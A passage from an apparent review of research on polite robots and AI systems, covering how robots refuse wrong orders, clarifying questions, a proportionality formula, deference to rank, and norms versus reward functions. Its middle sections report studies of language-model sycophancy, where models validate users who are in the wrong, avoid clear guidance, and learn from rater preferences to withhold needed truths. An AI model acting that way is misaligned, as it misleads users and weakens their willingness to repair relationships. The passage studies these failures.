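People answered differently when asked whether the reply's harshness matched how wrong the request was. A score of 4 meant a perfect match, and lower scores meant the reply was too polite. In 2026, the bald statement scored 3.75 and the formal apology 2.90. People may therefore feel that Riley deserves harsher words than they think a robot should use.

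A simpler explanation for the low ratings of the indirect replies is that neither contains a refusal. One participant complained that the robot "didn't even give a yes or no". A warm but clear reply, such as "Sorry, friend, I can't give you Sam's code", would test whether people object to the informality or to the missing answer.

### Which reason to give

Sometimes an order is both wrong and impossible for the robot to carry out. If the robot says only that it can't obey, it helps the person save face but may suggest that it would obey if it could. If it gives only the moral reason, it may seem more capable than it is.

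*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), by Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, studied how a robot should refuse an order, using videos shown to 97 Americans. In the videos, someone tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The researchers varied the difficulty of the order through the action, from pushing, the easiest, to throwing, which was nearly impossible for the robot. They varied its wrongness separately, through the cup's contents. Each participant saw three of the nine orders and chose among four refusals for each.

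| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 | 45% |
| Moral reason and inability | 126 | 43% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |
| Inability only | 13 | 4% |

Almost nine out of ten choices included the moral reason. Neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the action affected people's preferences.

Those who wanted only the moral reason often thought that adding the reason about the robot's ability weakened it. One wrote that the robot's ability to throw "should not be the decisive factor". Those who wanted both reasons thought people should know the robot's limits, and some hoped that hearing about them would stop the person from insisting. It could also have the opposite effect, since someone who hears that a cup is too difficult for the robot to throw may tell it to push the cup instead.

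The researchers had told participants what the robot could do, so they already knew about its abilities. People who don't know a robot might find this information more useful. Participants also thought that even pushing an empty cup onto Gabbie was wrong, so the results can't show much about trivial offences. But for orders that are plainly wrong, a program that checks the robot's abilities first and stops at the first problem would produce the least popular explanation.

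### "Which one should I destroy?"

A robot can also seem to accept an order before it has agreed or refused. Dialogue software often generates a clarifying question as soon as it detects an ambiguous order, before any other part of the program has checked whether the order is permissible. For example, if someone says "Destroy the computer" and there are two computers, the robot asks which one.

Grice's account of conversation explains why this is a problem. Listeners assume that people ask only for information they need, and the robot needs to know which computer is meant only if it is willing to destroy one. Refusing later doesn't fully correct the impression that it is willing. If the robot asks "The left one?" and then refuses to destroy that one, it still hasn't said whether it would destroy the one on the right.

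*Agency and Influence* (Jackson, 2022) reports an experiment in which 60 people read about a robot facing two important laboratory computers. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. Half then read an exchange in which they told the robot to inspect "the computer" and it asked which one. The other half read the same exchange with "destroy" in place of "inspect". Everyone then answered both questions again.

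After the exchange about destroying, people were more inclined to think the robot would find destroying permissible, and they became more lenient about it themselves. The evidence for both changes was strong, though it was weaker for the change in their own judgement.

However, the two groups read different orders as well as different questions. Someone who reads an order to destroy a computer may assume the computer is scrap, whatever the robot replies.

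*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) describes an algorithm that keeps a robot from asking careless clarifying questions by checking permissibility first. The algorithm lists everything the order could refer to, then simulates carrying out the order for each possibility in a temporary copy of the robot's model of the world. If the simulation requires a forbidden action or state, or something the robot can't do, the algorithm records the reason and rules that possibility out. The robot's reply depends on how many possibilities are left.

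In their example, the robot can see a red notebook, a green notebook, a plastic vase and a fragile vase. Under its rules, it must not destroy anything or fetch the fragile vase.

| Order | Acceptable meanings | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the notebook" | Two | Asks whether the person means the red or the green one |
| "Get the vase" | One | Says it assumes the plastic one, explains why it can't get the other, and fetches it |
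| "Destroy the notebook" | None | Refuses to destroy either and gives the reason |

When the robot does ask a question, it mentions only the acceptable options, so it never offers to do something it would refuse.

Jackson and Williams tested the algorithm with 80 people. Each watched one of two videos in which someone alone in an office tells Pepper to steal "the cash box" as a bonus. In one video, Pepper asks whether to steal the green box or the red one. In the other, it uses the new algorithm and says that it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden.

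People who saw the refusal thought the theft less permissible than those who saw the question, and were much less likely to think Pepper would consider it permissible. They also found the refusal more appropriate and the robot more intelligent. Both groups heard the same order, so the robot's reply must have caused the difference. But nobody rated the theft before watching, so it is unclear whether the refusal strengthened people's disapproval or the question weakened it.

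The algorithm has practical limits. An order like "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands of meanings in a cluttered building, too many to simulate or to list aloud. When only one meaning is acceptable, the algorithm treats that one as what the person meant, but this is less plausible when dozens of other meanings are forbidden. It also uses the same blunt wording to refuse every forbidden action, so a robot could still be too harsh about a minor offence. Jackson and Williams suggest that the wording may need to depend on how serious the offence is.

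### Gender and verbal abuse

How people judge a refusal also depends on gender. Jackson repeated the Battleship experiment with 118 people and a robot with either a male or a female name and voice. Men tended to like the "male" robot more after a rebuke and the "female" robot less. Women tended to prefer a robot of the same gender as the student it was refusing. These patterns came from complicated statistical interactions, and the individual comparisons behind them weren't significant. They are still a reason to test refusals with more than one voice, because a designer who tests only one may mistake a reaction to the robot's gender for a reaction to its words.

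Jackson's dissertation also covers abuse aimed at the robot, in a study with 225 participants in the United States, Sweden and Japan. In a video, a young man insults a female-sounding robot and says that girls belong in the kitchen. Depending on the version, the robot refuses to respond, insults him back, or argues that "gender balanced teams make better robots". Viewers found the robot more credible when it argued back than when it refused to respond. Given a list of other strategies, viewers in all three countries favoured showing understanding without apologising. An apologetic version came second in Japan but last in the United States and Sweden.

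### A formula for proportion

The young man insulted the robot in front of a young woman, so its answer affected her as well. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, propose a formula for choosing a response when other people are present. They call it naive and use it mainly to show what a better one would need. It adds two parts:

utility of a response = moral utility + social utility

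The moral utility is the sum, over everyone present including the offender, of

|*S*ₐ − *S*ᵢ| − |*S*ₐ − *S*꜀| − β|*S*ₐ − *S*꜀|

- *S*ₐ is how serious the offence actually is.
- *S*ᵢ is how serious observer *i* believes it is, so |*S*ₐ − *S*ᵢ| is the size of that person's mistake.
- *S*꜀ is how serious the robot's response makes it sound, so |*S*ₐ − *S*꜀| is the mistake the response conveys. The first two terms together measure how much the robot corrects the observer.
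- β sets an extra penalty for misrepresenting the offence. It might be higher for a robot teacher than for a robot tour guide.

The social utility is the negative of the sum of *I* × *F* over the same people, where *F* is the face threat in the response and *I* is how much the offender cares about looking good to each person observing.

This example applies the formula to the hint and the wallet, using invented scores. The student who asks and a friend are present, β is 0, and *I* is 1 for both students. The indirect question makes an offence sound like a 3 out of 10 and has a face threat of 0.5. The rebuke makes it sound like an 8 and has a face threat of 2. Asking for a hint has an actual severity of 2, but both students think it's a 0. Looking in the wallet has an actual severity of 8, but one student thinks it's a 4 and the other a 7.

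| | Moral utility | Social utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint, indirect question | 2 | −1 | **1** |
| Hint, rebuke | −8 | −4 | −12 |
| Wallet, indirect question | −5 | −1 | −6 |
| Wallet, rebuke | 5 | −4 | **1** |

Following the rule of proportion, the robot responds to the hint with a question and to the wallet with a rebuke. The observers' beliefs affect only whether the robot speaks, not which response it chooses, because |*S*ₐ − *S*ᵢ| is the same for every response. If silence counts as zero, a robot that sees bad behaviour should object when the observers underestimate its severity by enough, and keep quiet when they already know how bad it is.

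Wen and Williams explain why each part is harder to model than it looks. The actual seriousness, *S*ₐ, assumes an agreed standard, but standards vary between cultures and between people within them. In the 2026 study by Mott and colleagues, one participant thought a harsher reply would be fair if Riley had a history of such requests, so the same words from two people might need different scores.

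The formula adds up the observers with equal weight, although correcting the offender may matter more than correcting a bystander. It also counts only the offender's face, but the robot's objection may affect other people too. A victim may be glad that the robot spoke up, or may resent it for taking away the chance to reply. Someone who has unknowingly done the same thing may also feel accused.

The social part also grows in proportion to the audience, but Wen and Williams point out that adding ten people to an audience of two probably makes more difference to the person being shamed than adding ten to an audience of 102.

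Finally, the formula treats every face threat as a loss. Some embarrassment may help a person learn, and Confucian ethics values a sense of shame as part of moral growth. But if the formula counted causing shame as a gain, the robot might look for chances to humiliate people in public.

Wen and Williams also worry about robots "norm policing" and becoming tools of surveillance. Participants in the 2026 study raised this concern unprompted. When asked what else they would want to know about the robot, about 20 of the 200 mentioned the data it collected or who might receive it, and 16 were concerned about its power over workers. Riley could lose a job even after a gentle refusal if the robot also reports the request to a manager, and the formula does not account for that risk.

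## When does politeness conflict with honesty or fairness?

Polite people sometimes withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, and they often take more care with some people's feelings than with others'. A machine that copies human manners can pick up both habits.

### Weighing honesty against kindness

Yoon's model treats a polite remark as a compromise between the speaker's goals of informing the listener, making the listener feel good and giving a certain impression. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this model to estimate how much weight language models give to each goal.

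The researchers gave the models Yoon's scenarios, such as one where someone has baked a cake and asks how it tasted. The prompt stated the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the model picked one of eight remarks. The researchers then worked out which weights best explained the model's choices. They also estimated the impression the speaker wanted to give, on a scale from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative).

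On that scale, people in Yoon's experiment scored 0.49 when their goal was to inform and 0.37 when it was to be kind. Models with no stated goal leaned towards information, and versions that reason before answering scored about 0.2 higher than versions that don't. Allowing more reasoning made no further difference. The reasoning versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had a higher weight on informing the listener, and Anthropic's also had a lower weight on kindness. Google's models showed no significant change in any weight. But OpenAI's and Google's reasoning versions were different models from the ones without reasoning, so other differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

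Instructions shifted the models in much the same direction as they shifted people, but further. Models told to make someone feel good put more weight on seeming kind, but little on being informative or on the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues see this as characteristic of sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. The change was sharpest between no reasoning and a little reasoning, so reasoning, which makes a model more candid by default, may also make it flatter more thoroughly when someone asks for flattery.

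The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, on each of two collections of preference ratings. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. Ratings that rewarded truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight the models gave to information, while ratings that stressed being helpful and harmless raised the weight they gave to kindness. The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the choice of ratings, since Qwen stayed more informative than Llama with both collections. A developer who wants a franker model may therefore need to look at its training before the preference ratings.

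### Social sycophancy

In these scenarios the prompt supplies the honest opinion, and the model only decides how to express it. When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, the model must also form an opinion, usually after hearing only one side.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions of this kind, using a benchmark they first released in 2025. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face. A model can protect positive face by validating the user's feelings or taking their side, and negative face by avoiding clear guidance or not challenging their assumptions. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels matched human annotators' labels at least 83% of the time. The table compares models with people who answered the same 3,027 requests for advice.

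| Answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

The gap was about as wide for 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. One writer had spent two years with a girlfriend while pretending to be broke, and GPT-4o replied that this seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

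To test whether models that disagree with Reddit are just applying different standards, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 disputes in which readers had cleared the writer and used GPT-4o to retell each one from the other party's side. On average, the models' answers cleared both parties in 48% of disputes. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for a small Llama model. It can be reasonable to clear both parties, but probably not in half of the disputes.

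The ratings that developers use for training may be part of the cause. In the advice questions Cheng and colleagues examined, 38% of the answers that raters preferred validated the user, compared with 33% of the answers they rejected. Training can magnify this small difference. If a flattering answer wins 55% of comparisons with a frank one, a system trained only to win will flatter every time. Raters also judge an answer when they read it, so they can tell whether it is pleasant but not whether the user later loses a friend because nobody suggested an apology. A system rewarded for protecting face can therefore learn to withhold what a person needs to know.

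In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a franker one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot came away about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those who talked to the franker one. Across this and two experiments with written scenarios, people trusted the sycophantic answers more and were more inclined to use the system again. The experiments measured intentions, so they don't show whether people actually apologised less.

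### Frankness without coldness

The obvious remedy is to tell a model to put accuracy first. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tried this with eight recent models. They score honesty and support separately because, they argue, *ELEPHANT* can count ordinary sympathy as a fault. In their test, a simulated user argues with the model over five replies. The model fails on honesty if, for instance, it gives in merely because the user insists, and on support if it ignores or distorts what the user says about their feelings. The table gives failure rates for two of the models under three sets of instructions.

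| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: honesty | Gemini 3.8 Flash: support | GPT-6 Astra: honesty | GPT-6 Astra: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Putting accuracy first made the models much more honest but often cold. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth avoided the coldness but lost some of the gain in honesty. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote those instructions to suit their own scoring rules and chose scenarios that were likely to provoke failures, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday conversations. They also found that 94% of the honesty failures came after the first reply, so single-question tests would miss them.

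Other research suggests that warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to be warm gave more wrong answers, and that the increase was larger when the user had stated a belief. In the studies behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 people rated chatbots based on their conversations, and higher ratings of sycophancy consistently went with higher ratings of empathy. The *FIGS* results show that this link isn't fixed, since the same model could be kind and mostly honest when instructed to be both.

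Models also flatter some people more than others. Using the 2025 version of the benchmark, Cheng, Yu and colleagues found in *Social Sycophancy* (2025) that models excused writers at fault more often when the writer mentioned a husband or boyfriend than when the writer mentioned a wife or girlfriend.

A model's sycophancy also varies with how people reach it. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated parts of *ELEPHANT* with four newer models, through both the consumer websites and the interfaces that software developers use. Overall, ChatGPT was sycophantic in 82% of cases on its website and 64% through the developer interface. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic on their websites, but DeepSeek was less so. Klem and Peters point out that people with technical skills may get franker advice than everyone else. They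 couldn't tell what caused the differences, though companies often instruct their consumer products to be warm.

### Deference to powerful people

In Brown and Levinson's politeness formula, speakers treat people more carefully the more power those people have. The formula only describes how people talk, but a program that uses it to choose its words makes this unequal treatment a policy.

The policy affects who goes first as well as what the robot says. On the invented scale from the hospital example, a robot makes an apologetic request at a total of 8 to 10, hints at 11 to 13, and stays silent above that. Suppose the robot wants the lift, a large favour worth 4 points, and has never met the other person waiting, which adds 5. If that person is a porter with a power score of 1, the total is 10 and the robot asks to go first. If she is the hospital's director, with a score of 5, the total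 is 14 and the robot waits silently. Over a year, the robot would go ahead of porters many times but never ahead of a director.

A program that infers rank from manners, as Miller's can, may make this worse by deferring more to someone who gives curt orders than to someone who says "please". People would learn that the robot defers to them more when they are rude.

A designer can avoid much of this by giving everyone the same power score. The robot apologetically asks both the porter and the director if everyone scores 1, but asks neither if everyone scores 5. A designer who wants the robot to show everyone great respect therefore also has to change the points at which it starts hinting or falls silent.

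Another option is to set the score by role, so that a nurse in charge of medicines has authority over the robot that carries them, but the director has none over who takes the lift. Lumer and Buschmeier's respondents also judged power over a robot by its role. But roles can reproduce rank, since "consultant" and "cleaner" are roles too, so the designer has to ask what authority a role gives over a particular request.

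A robot can give everyone the same power score and still treat people differently. Giving up the lift is harder for a wheelchair user than for someone who can take the stairs, so the term for the size of the request should be larger for the wheelchair user. Some people may still feel slighted when a robot speaks to them as it speaks to their juniors. A designer could reduce the offence by having the robot use the more formal wording with everybody.

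A robot's low status can also cause unfairness. Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Behind the Robot*, point out that giving a robot low priority may also give low priority to the person it represents. If a patient who can't leave her bed sends a robot for water and it lets everyone go ahead of it, she has to wait. Hou, Cheon and Jung, in *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe power as pervasive in such encounters but largely unexplored.

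### Whose norms should a machine follow?

A robot that learns manners by copying the people around it will learn their bad manners too. Suppose hospital staff stand aside for doctors but walk straight at cleaners. This can be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense even if most of the staff privately dislike it. A robot that does the same gives everyone another example of compliance, which helps sustain the norm. *Implications of AI bias in HRI* (2023) warns that robots may become more influential because designers are making them follow social norms.

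Learning from disapproval has a similar problem. *Who is responsible?* (2025) argues that ordinary practices of blame ignore power and discrimination. If people scold a cleaner for blocking a corridor but say nothing to a surgeon who does the same, a robot trained on their reactions will learn that only cleaners have to keep the corridor clear.

Researchers disagree about what a machine should do instead:

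- **Follow the local group.** Moon's work on the lift and Malle's method for teaching norms both start from what people in a particular place expect. This respects local custom, but the answer depends on whom the designer counts as the group. Managers and cleaners might describe different norms for the same corridor.
- **Challenge unjust norms.** Williams (2025), in *Degrees of Freedom*, argues that roboticists tend to reinforce white patriarchal structures of power and could subvert them instead. Katie Winkle put a version of this into practice. ISPR's *Can feminist robots challenge our biases?* (2022) describes her study of whether a robot that answers back to sexist remarks, instead of staying subservient, could change young people's gender biases. This approach gives designers a good deal of influence over strangers' morals, and Wen and Williams themselves worry about robots that police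 norms.
- **Let the affected parties argue.** Alcaraz's stakeholder programs do this. They make disagreements visible, but somebody still has to decide how to rank the stakeholders when their arguments are evenly matched.

Cheng and colleagues test whether a model judges both sides of a dispute by the same standard, which lets them avoid choosing a norm. Consistency is a useful minimum, but it doesn't guarantee fairness, because a model that always sided with parents against their children would pass the test.

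Bicchieri's distinction between social and moral norms offers a partial answer. A robot can follow arbitrary local customs, such as how to greet people, because they do little harm. It would need a stronger reason to follow a custom that always disadvantages the same people, since other people's compliance doesn't excuse a moral wrong. This leaves open who decides which customs are wrong, but it means a designer can't justify following a custom solely because all the locals do.

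Some clashes between social norms involve no injustice. Some visitors to a hospital may come from places where people chat with strangers, and others from places where they don't. A robot can adapt to each of them, because what it says to one visitor needn't affect the next. This doesn't work when people have to coordinate. If half the people in a corridor keep left and half keep right, the robot should choose one side and make its choice obvious.

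Deciding who goes first is harder, because letting one person go first makes another wait. If one family expects the eldest to enter the lift first and another expects people to go in the order they arrived, the robot will disappoint somebody. The hospital could post its own rule so that both families at least know what to expect. Asking the families is another option, but people who are less confident or speak the language less well may give way even when they mind.

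### Is a machine's politeness insincere?

When a person says "Sorry to trouble you", the listener can assume at least some concern. A robot may produce the same words because a program added up three numbers. The complaint is that the robot claims a feeling it doesn't have, and gets people's cooperation by doing so.

One reply is that human politeness is often no more sincere than a robot's. Goffman thought much everyday agreement was lip service, and speakers in Yoon's experiment were tactful more to protect their own image than to spare the listener's feelings. Polite wording is still useful, because "could you possibly" makes a request easier to refuse whether or not the speaker feels anything.

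A second reply, that nobody is fooled, is incomplete because knowing that a machine is talking doesn't seem to protect people from its influence. Lumer and Buschmeier's interviewees did expect no social motives behind a robot's polite language. But in one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, some participants thought that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, and this made no significant difference to how far a sycophantic reply shifted their judgement.

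The reply's tone, whether warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike, also made no significant difference. The harm came from telling people they were right when they weren't. This suggests that designers should worry less about a robot's "please" and "sorry" than about false reassurance.

Some polite phrases, however, make claims. A robot that calls someone "friend", as Mott's did, implies a closeness that may not exist. A designer can restrict a robot to courtesies that match its behaviour. "After you" is honest if the robot then waits. To say "I can see you're in a hurry" honestly, the robot needs some way to detect that the person is hurrying.

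## Are norms a better target for alignment than utility functions?

A robot that says "After you" and then waits may be following a rule about doors or maximising a utility function that penalises the other person's delay, and an onlooker can't tell which. Debates about whether norms or utility functions are the better basis for alignment often combine three questions: whether a reward function can express a norm, whether a machine can learn the norm by watching people, and whether the machine should follow the norm or the utility function when they conflict.

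### The consent experiment

Kasenberg and colleagues designed a small problem to show that some norms don't fit into a reward function. A care robot should help an ailing person if and only if she wants help. At each time step there is a 10% chance that she gives consent and a 10% chance that she withdraws it, and her last signal stands until she gives another.

The state in Kasenberg and colleagues' Markov decision process contains three facts: whether the robot helped at the previous step, whether the person is now giving consent, and whether she is now withdrawing it. In 80% of steps she gives no signal, and the right action then depends on her last signal, which may have come long before and isn't included in the state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) normally infers a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step, and an agent can always maximise such a reward by looking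 only at the present state. The researchers therefore concluded that IRL can't learn this norm.

To test this, they programmed a demonstrator to follow the norm and recorded 30 runs of 30 steps each. An IRL program inferred a reward function from the recordings, and a second robot then maximised it. In each of 500 trials, the second robot acted wrongly in 30% to 70% of time steps, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. It either helped without consent or withheld help that the person wanted.

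The experiment proves less than it seems to, because the state shows whether the robot helped at the previous step. A robot that has obeyed so far can therefore use its last action as a record of the person's last signal. It does what the person says when she gives a signal, and otherwise repeats its last action. This policy uses only the present state, and it follows the norm from the first signal onwards. A reward function that gave one point for each action that matches the policy would produce this behavior.

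The IRL program probably missed this solution because the researchers described the reward with one feature for each of the six possible states, so it could depend on the state but not on the robot's action there. In this problem, the robot's action determines only whether the next state records that it helped, and the person's next signal is random. If helping leads to states with higher rewards from one starting point, it does so from all of them. The best policy under such a reward is therefore to help always or never, whatever the person has signaled, unless helping and not helping lead to equal rewards.

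*Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), an earlier paper from the same group, gives a better example. It describes an MDP with three states, which work like two rooms joined by a corridor. The norms require the robot to go back and forth between the rooms, so the right move in the corridor depends on which room it came from. But the state shows only that the robot is in the corridor. If it always turns towards the second room, it never gets back to the first, and if it chooses at random, it goes wrong half the time. No Markov reward on these three states can make it alternate reliably.

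Many manners depend on what happened earlier. Whose turn it is at a narrow door depends on who went last time, and whether a robot may enter a patient's room depends on whether she has asked it to stay out.

### Inferring a rule from behaviour

Kasenberg and colleagues propose an alternative to IRL called norm inference. A program watches behaviour and searches for a rule, written in linear temporal logic (LTL), that would explain it. The search uses genetic programming, which repeatedly keeps the most promising formulas, alters them and combines them. The program prefers short formulas, and it also wants a low value of

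violation cost of the observed behaviour − violation cost of random behaviour

where the violation cost measures how badly a course of action breaks the rule.

Subtracting the second cost eliminates empty rules. In an invented example, hospital porters break the rule "never enter an occupied doorway" at a cost of 0.2, while someone moving at random would break it at a cost of 3, so the rule scores 0.2 − 3 = −2.8. Nobody breaks the rule "never walk through a wall", even when moving at random, so it scores 0 and the program learns nothing from the porters' compliance. The program keeps each formula that no other formula beats on both length and fit, which may leave a choice between a short, rough rule and a longer, more exact one.

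The researchers didn't run norm inference on the consent problem. The program could in principle find that norm, since LTL can express it, but the formula is complex and they expected the search to take a long time. They instead tested the opposite case, inferring rules from the behaviour of an agent that has none. This agent moved around a grid of 16 squares, each with a random reward, and a fifth of its moves went in the wrong direction. The program inferred some rules from 30 runs and then followed them. Over 50 trials, it often earned nearly as much reward as the agent it learned from.

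Kasenberg and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and aims, whether or not it has them. Their result suggests that looking for rules can be useful even when there are none. But the grid was an easy test, because an agent there can usually do well by going to a good square and staying near it, which a short rule can describe. The two experiments also used different tasks, so neither shows that norm inference is better than IRL at learning the same norm.

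A program that learns by watching also depends on whom it watches. Arnold and colleagues give the example of an agent in a shop that can buy a trinket it values at $60 for $30, or walk out without paying and risk a penalty of 100. Buying gains it 30 points. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, stealing gains 60 − 100*p* on average, so an agent that maximises reward will steal whenever *p* is below 0.3. An IRL program that watches this agent will learn to steal too. Norm inference would have the same problem, since the rule "leave without paying" also fits the thief's behaviour, but a person who read the rule could see what was wrong with it.

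### Adding memory to the state

Adding the person's last signal to the state would solve the consent problem. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this but question how a designer would know to add it, since knowing which part of the past will matter to a norm practically means knowing the norm already. Adding the whole past doesn't help either, because the robot would never be in the same state twice and couldn't apply what it had learned in one state to another. The remaining option is a program that determines what to remember as it learns. They point out that norm inference is such a program, because the automaton built from each LTL formula stores exactly the history that the formula needs.

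A reward function can have the same kind of memory. A reward machine is an automaton that switches between reward functions when certain events happen. For the care robot, it would have two states, "help wanted", in which the robot earns a point for helping, and "help not wanted", in which it earns a point for holding back. Giving or withdrawing consent switches the state. The robot follows the norm while still maximising reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends both temporal logic and reward machines for preferences that extend over time, such as wanting to keep a promise.

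Other researchers have identified more precisely what rewards can't express. *Reward is not enough* (2022) cites a study which found that some desirable tasks have no suitable Markov reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the claim that all goals amount to maximising a sum of rewards, and sets out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), these conditions mean that a reward function can't represent values that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. Adding memory doesn't solve that problem. If a hospital can't say how many minutes of a porter's time are worth one slight to a patient's dignity, a reward function that covers both will still contain an exchange rate between them.

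Utility functions can be more flexible than Markov rewards because they can score a whole history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this flexibility makes them harder to learn. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples better. But a utility function that gives one point to that exact sequence of purchases and zero to any other fits just as well, and it doesn't help predict what she will buy next. Inferring utilities therefore requires some restriction on which functions count as reasonable, just as inferring norms requires a preference for short rules.

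The consent experiment applied an IRL algorithm that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000 to a problem with six states. Today's agents built on language models usually keep a record of the conversation, so they have access to the person's last signal. They can also generalise from one history to a similar one, which weakens the objection that no state ever repeats. Kasenberg and colleagues anticipated some of this when they suggested that a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step, might store the relevant history.

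An agent that has a record may not use the right part of it. Wynn and colleagues' newcomer rarely followed the group's norm even with a memory of past discussions, and the planners in NormAct mostly ignored queues they could see. For such agents, whether training has taught them to notice when a norm applies matters more than whether a reward function can express it.

### Being able to name the norm

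Arnold and colleagues consider the main weakness of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to be that a robot might learn the right behaviour perfectly and still be unable to explain it. When people judge an action, they ask what the agent intended, what its reasons were, which norm it was following, and what it would have done in other circumstances. A machine that has only inferred a reward function lacks the information to answer these questions.

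In their example, someone asks a robot standing in a queue what it is doing. The robot could say that this is what it has learned that standing in line means, that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how a queue works. The first answer describes its training, the second its purpose and the third the norm. Someone who thinks the robot has joined the wrong queue needs the second answer, and someone who thinks it has pushed in needs the third.

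Behaviour alone may not show which norm someone is following. One person who sees a patient in pain calls a nurse, and another holds the patient's hand. A program that only compares actions would find that they did different things, although both were following the norm of attending to someone in pain.

The other half of the argument is that norms are easier to correct. If the robot can say "I go first when I'm carrying medicine", a nurse can reply "only if it's urgent", and a program that stores the norm as a sentence or formula can add the condition. If the robot instead has a reward function inside a neural network, someone has to collect new examples and retrain it without knowing what else will change. Arnold and colleagues stress that the correction may have to happen during the interaction, before a mistake gets worse.

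Language models have weakened this argument since 2017. They can give all three answers about the queue, and people can correct them in plain words. The models that Kim and colleagues tested followed reversed holiday customs without retraining. But a model can fluently explain its behaviour by citing a norm that had no influence on it. To check, one can change the norm and see whether the behaviour changes, as Kim and colleagues did. With an explicit rule, one can also inspect the part of the program that used it.

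### What a single total leaves out

A porter's behaviour reflects both what he wants and what the people around him expect, and a single reward function combines the two. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) presents learning a community's norms as a separate research programme from learning preferences. It argues that when a choice matters to a group, a person's preference often results from predicting how the group will react. Learning what the group would punish requires studying stable patterns in the group, not one person's choices.

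Suppose porters give a stranger's waiting time a weight of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from kindness and 0.5 from worrying about what colleagues would think. (These figures are invented.) An IRL program learns only the total. In the doorway example at the start, the robot yields if the weight is above 0.625, so it yields whether or not the building has the norm. That is correct where the norm exists. But if only kindness counts in a building without the norm, the weight there should be 0.3 and the robot should go first.

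*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) examines reinforcement learning using ideas from the philosophy of norms. It finds that a single moral reward can represent only one kind of moral reason, as a larger or smaller number. People usually have several reasons of different kinds, and a reason remains a reason even when others outweigh it. If someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner because she stopped to save a drowning child, she did the right thing, but the promise explains why she feels she should apologise.

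This matters for politeness because many apologies are for justified acts. The robot carrying urgent medicine is right to go first, but it still owes the person at the door an apology. If it only calculates that going first has the higher total utility, that calculation gives it no reason to apologise.

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) call the general difficulty the "flattening problem". They argue that most agents compress their practical goals, the constraints on them and the way the two fit together into one policy, so people can't see the grounds for a decision or find the part they want to challenge. In their design, GRACE, one module stores reasons and an order of priority among them, and works out which types of action are permissible. A second module chooses the most useful permissible action, and a third blocks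 anything that doesn't comply. Unlike a single total, the order of priority shows which reason yields to which.

Their example is an AI therapist that starts with two reasons, to protect private information and to follow the patient's wishes, and ranks the patient's wishes higher. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The program keeps his location private and does nothing. A human adviser tells it that it should have reported the danger because it could foresee harm, and the program adds this reason and ranks it above privacy.

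The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. Nobody has specified whether preventing harm outranks his wishes, so both actions count as permissible and the choice passes to the module that pursues the therapist's practical goals, which may estimate the risk and whether an intervention would work. The explicit priority order settles the conflicts someone has already thought about and leaves the hardest one to something like a utility calculation. Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with scenarios and mention two proofs of concept, but they have not yet evaluated the full system.

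When an agent combines ranked reasons with expected outcomes, the ranking may no longer fully justify what it does. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) considers an agent that may depart from its highest-ranked reason when the consequences pass some threshold. The threshold then influences the decision without appearing in the ranking. The paper suggests letting expected outcomes change the ranking itself, so that the explanation includes them.

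A designer can avoid some of these problems by keeping the terms of a cost function separate. For example, a robot with a separate courtesy term could apologise whenever that term was above zero. The criticism applies more strongly to a neural network that has learned a single score from people's ratings.

### Standards fitted to a role

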